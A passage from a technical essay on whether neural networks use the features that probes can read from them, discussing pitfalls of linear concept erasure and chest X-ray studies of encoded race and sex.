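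Most of that information came from word embeddings trained beforehand on other text. When the embeddings started from random values, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance and nearly equal, so the network retained some information about tense in either case. This design resembles dropping a class more than merging two, because the training data for the task did not include the present tense.

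In a second experiment, which is closer to the case of an unlabelled attribute, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect c well above chance, though less accurately when the network's hidden layer was small. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks can encode a property incidentally, so probe accuracy doesn't show what a network relies on. They used text networks and a nonlinear probe, but Hermann and Lampinen also decoded unlabelled colours and shapes above chance, which fits that conclusion.

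### How removal can mislead

The most serious errors come from correlated features. For example, a researcher might remove "dog or not" over all ten classes instead of the difference between dogs and airplanes. Being a dog is correlated with the coarse label, because every dog has the label "airplane or dog".

In a fully collapsed network, dogs and airplanes lie at exactly the same point and the five label means are equally spaced. Making the mean for dogs equal to the mean for everything else moves both dogs and airplanes to the centre of the five clusters, where all five scores are equal. Coarse accuracy falls from 100% to about 84% if ties break at random. This drop appears to show that the network uses a distinction that the layer doesn't contain. Removing one random direction as a control would have almost no effect, so it would not reveal the mistake.

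He and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. If a two-way task and a two-way attribute are correlated, any edit that equalises the attribute's means both overall and within each task label removes all linear signal for the task. Their method, TC-LEACE, equalises the means only within each task label. For the merged pair, this amounts to fitting the eraser only on dogs and airplanes.

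The removed direction contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of photographs. If airplanes usually appear against the sky, the edit also removes some information about background colour, and that loss could explain a fall in coarse accuracy.

Incomplete erasure can instead hide real use of the distinction. LEACE guarantees equal class means only on the data used to fit it, which may not include all the relevant variation. In an invented example, coordinate 1 is +1 for airplanes and −1 for dogs, and coordinate 2 has the same values in daytime photographs but the opposite values in night-time ones. An eraser fitted on daytime photographs removes the direction (1, 1). Daytime airplanes and dogs then coincide, but night-time airplanes stay at (1, −1) and night-time dogs at (−1, 1).

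A linear edit can also leave information that nonlinear layers can use. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a linear edit to remove patients' sex from the hidden values of image networks, but a small neural network could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly from the edited values.

Later layers can make a removed property linearly readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So even if removing a property at one layer leaves the output unchanged, the network may still need that property.

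The last problem is that an edit may produce hidden values that no photograph would produce. The position (½, ½) in the example of fur and wings is one such case. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of interventions inside frozen image classifiers, raises this concern about setting values to zero. Replacing the values with an average gives a more typical state but ignores the rest of the image. The study also uses replacement values from a matching context. For a dog photograph, these could come from an airplane photograph with a similar background. If an unmatched edit lowers coarse accuracy, the cause may be the unusual hidden values rather than the missing distinction.

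### Evidence from image networks

Medical imaging offers the clearest evidence on the difference between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions. They froze the network and fitted a new final layer to predict patients' self-reported race. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, with 0.5 being chance.

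| Training of the hidden layers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, yet a probe could predict race from its hidden values as well as from the disease network's. The score therefore doesn't show that the disease network learned to recognise race in order to diagnose, or that its head uses race at all. Glocker and colleagues describe a successful probe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use, since two tasks can use the same features but weight them differently.

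Other tests of whether the network used race included plots of the main directions of variation in the hidden layer and statistical tests on the outputs. These gave no strong evidence that diagnosis relied on race, but some output scores differed slightly between racial groups, and the researchers caution that the plots could miss weak relationships. None of these methods altered the hidden values, so whether the network used race remains open.

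Kim and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on 230,697 chest X-rays. They used linear regression to remove one patient characteristic at a time from the networks' image representations, then trained a new linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 characteristics.

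How strongly a characteristic was statistically associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses. If a similar pattern held for coarse labels, a classifier would probably make little linear use of the difference between dogs and airplanes that share a label, because that difference has no association with the label. But Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, which allowed it to switch to other features, so their test measures whether a linear classifier needs the characteristic, not whether a network's existing head relies on it.

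Unequal error rates are another possible sign that a network uses a distinction. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) addresses networks trained on coarse labels that may classify some unlabelled subclasses less accurately than others. If a network gave the right coarse label to 99% of airplanes but only 90% of dogs, its output would differ between the two, but it still might not use the distinction, because dogs could be harder to tell from birds and horses.

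In the X-ray results, the AUC for findings differed between racial groups by an average of 0.071, and removing race from the hidden values only reduced this gap to 0.070. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which also probed disease classifiers for race, sex and age, argues instead that encoding such attributes leads to fairness gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures how fairness changes with the strength of the encoding. This correlation is more informative than a single probe score, but it doesn't show what a given network's head uses.

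No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed the difference between two merged classes from a vision network's hidden layer and then measured coarse accuracy. *Inference Dynamics* intervenes on shortcut cues instead, and finds that linear erasure removes almost all the linearly readable information about them. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) starts from a network trained only on coarse labels, such as "cat" for Persian cats, tabbies and cougars. It looks for a change to the input image that makes the network get the coarse label wrong for one subclass but not the others. If this works, the network must respond differently to the same change depending on the subclass, but editing pixels can't show which hidden features are responsible.

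The missing experiment would take little compute on Coarse CIFAR-10, because the network needs no further training. Removing the distinction between airplanes and dogs at several depths of Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18 would show at which layers, if any, the answer "airplane or dog" depends on it.
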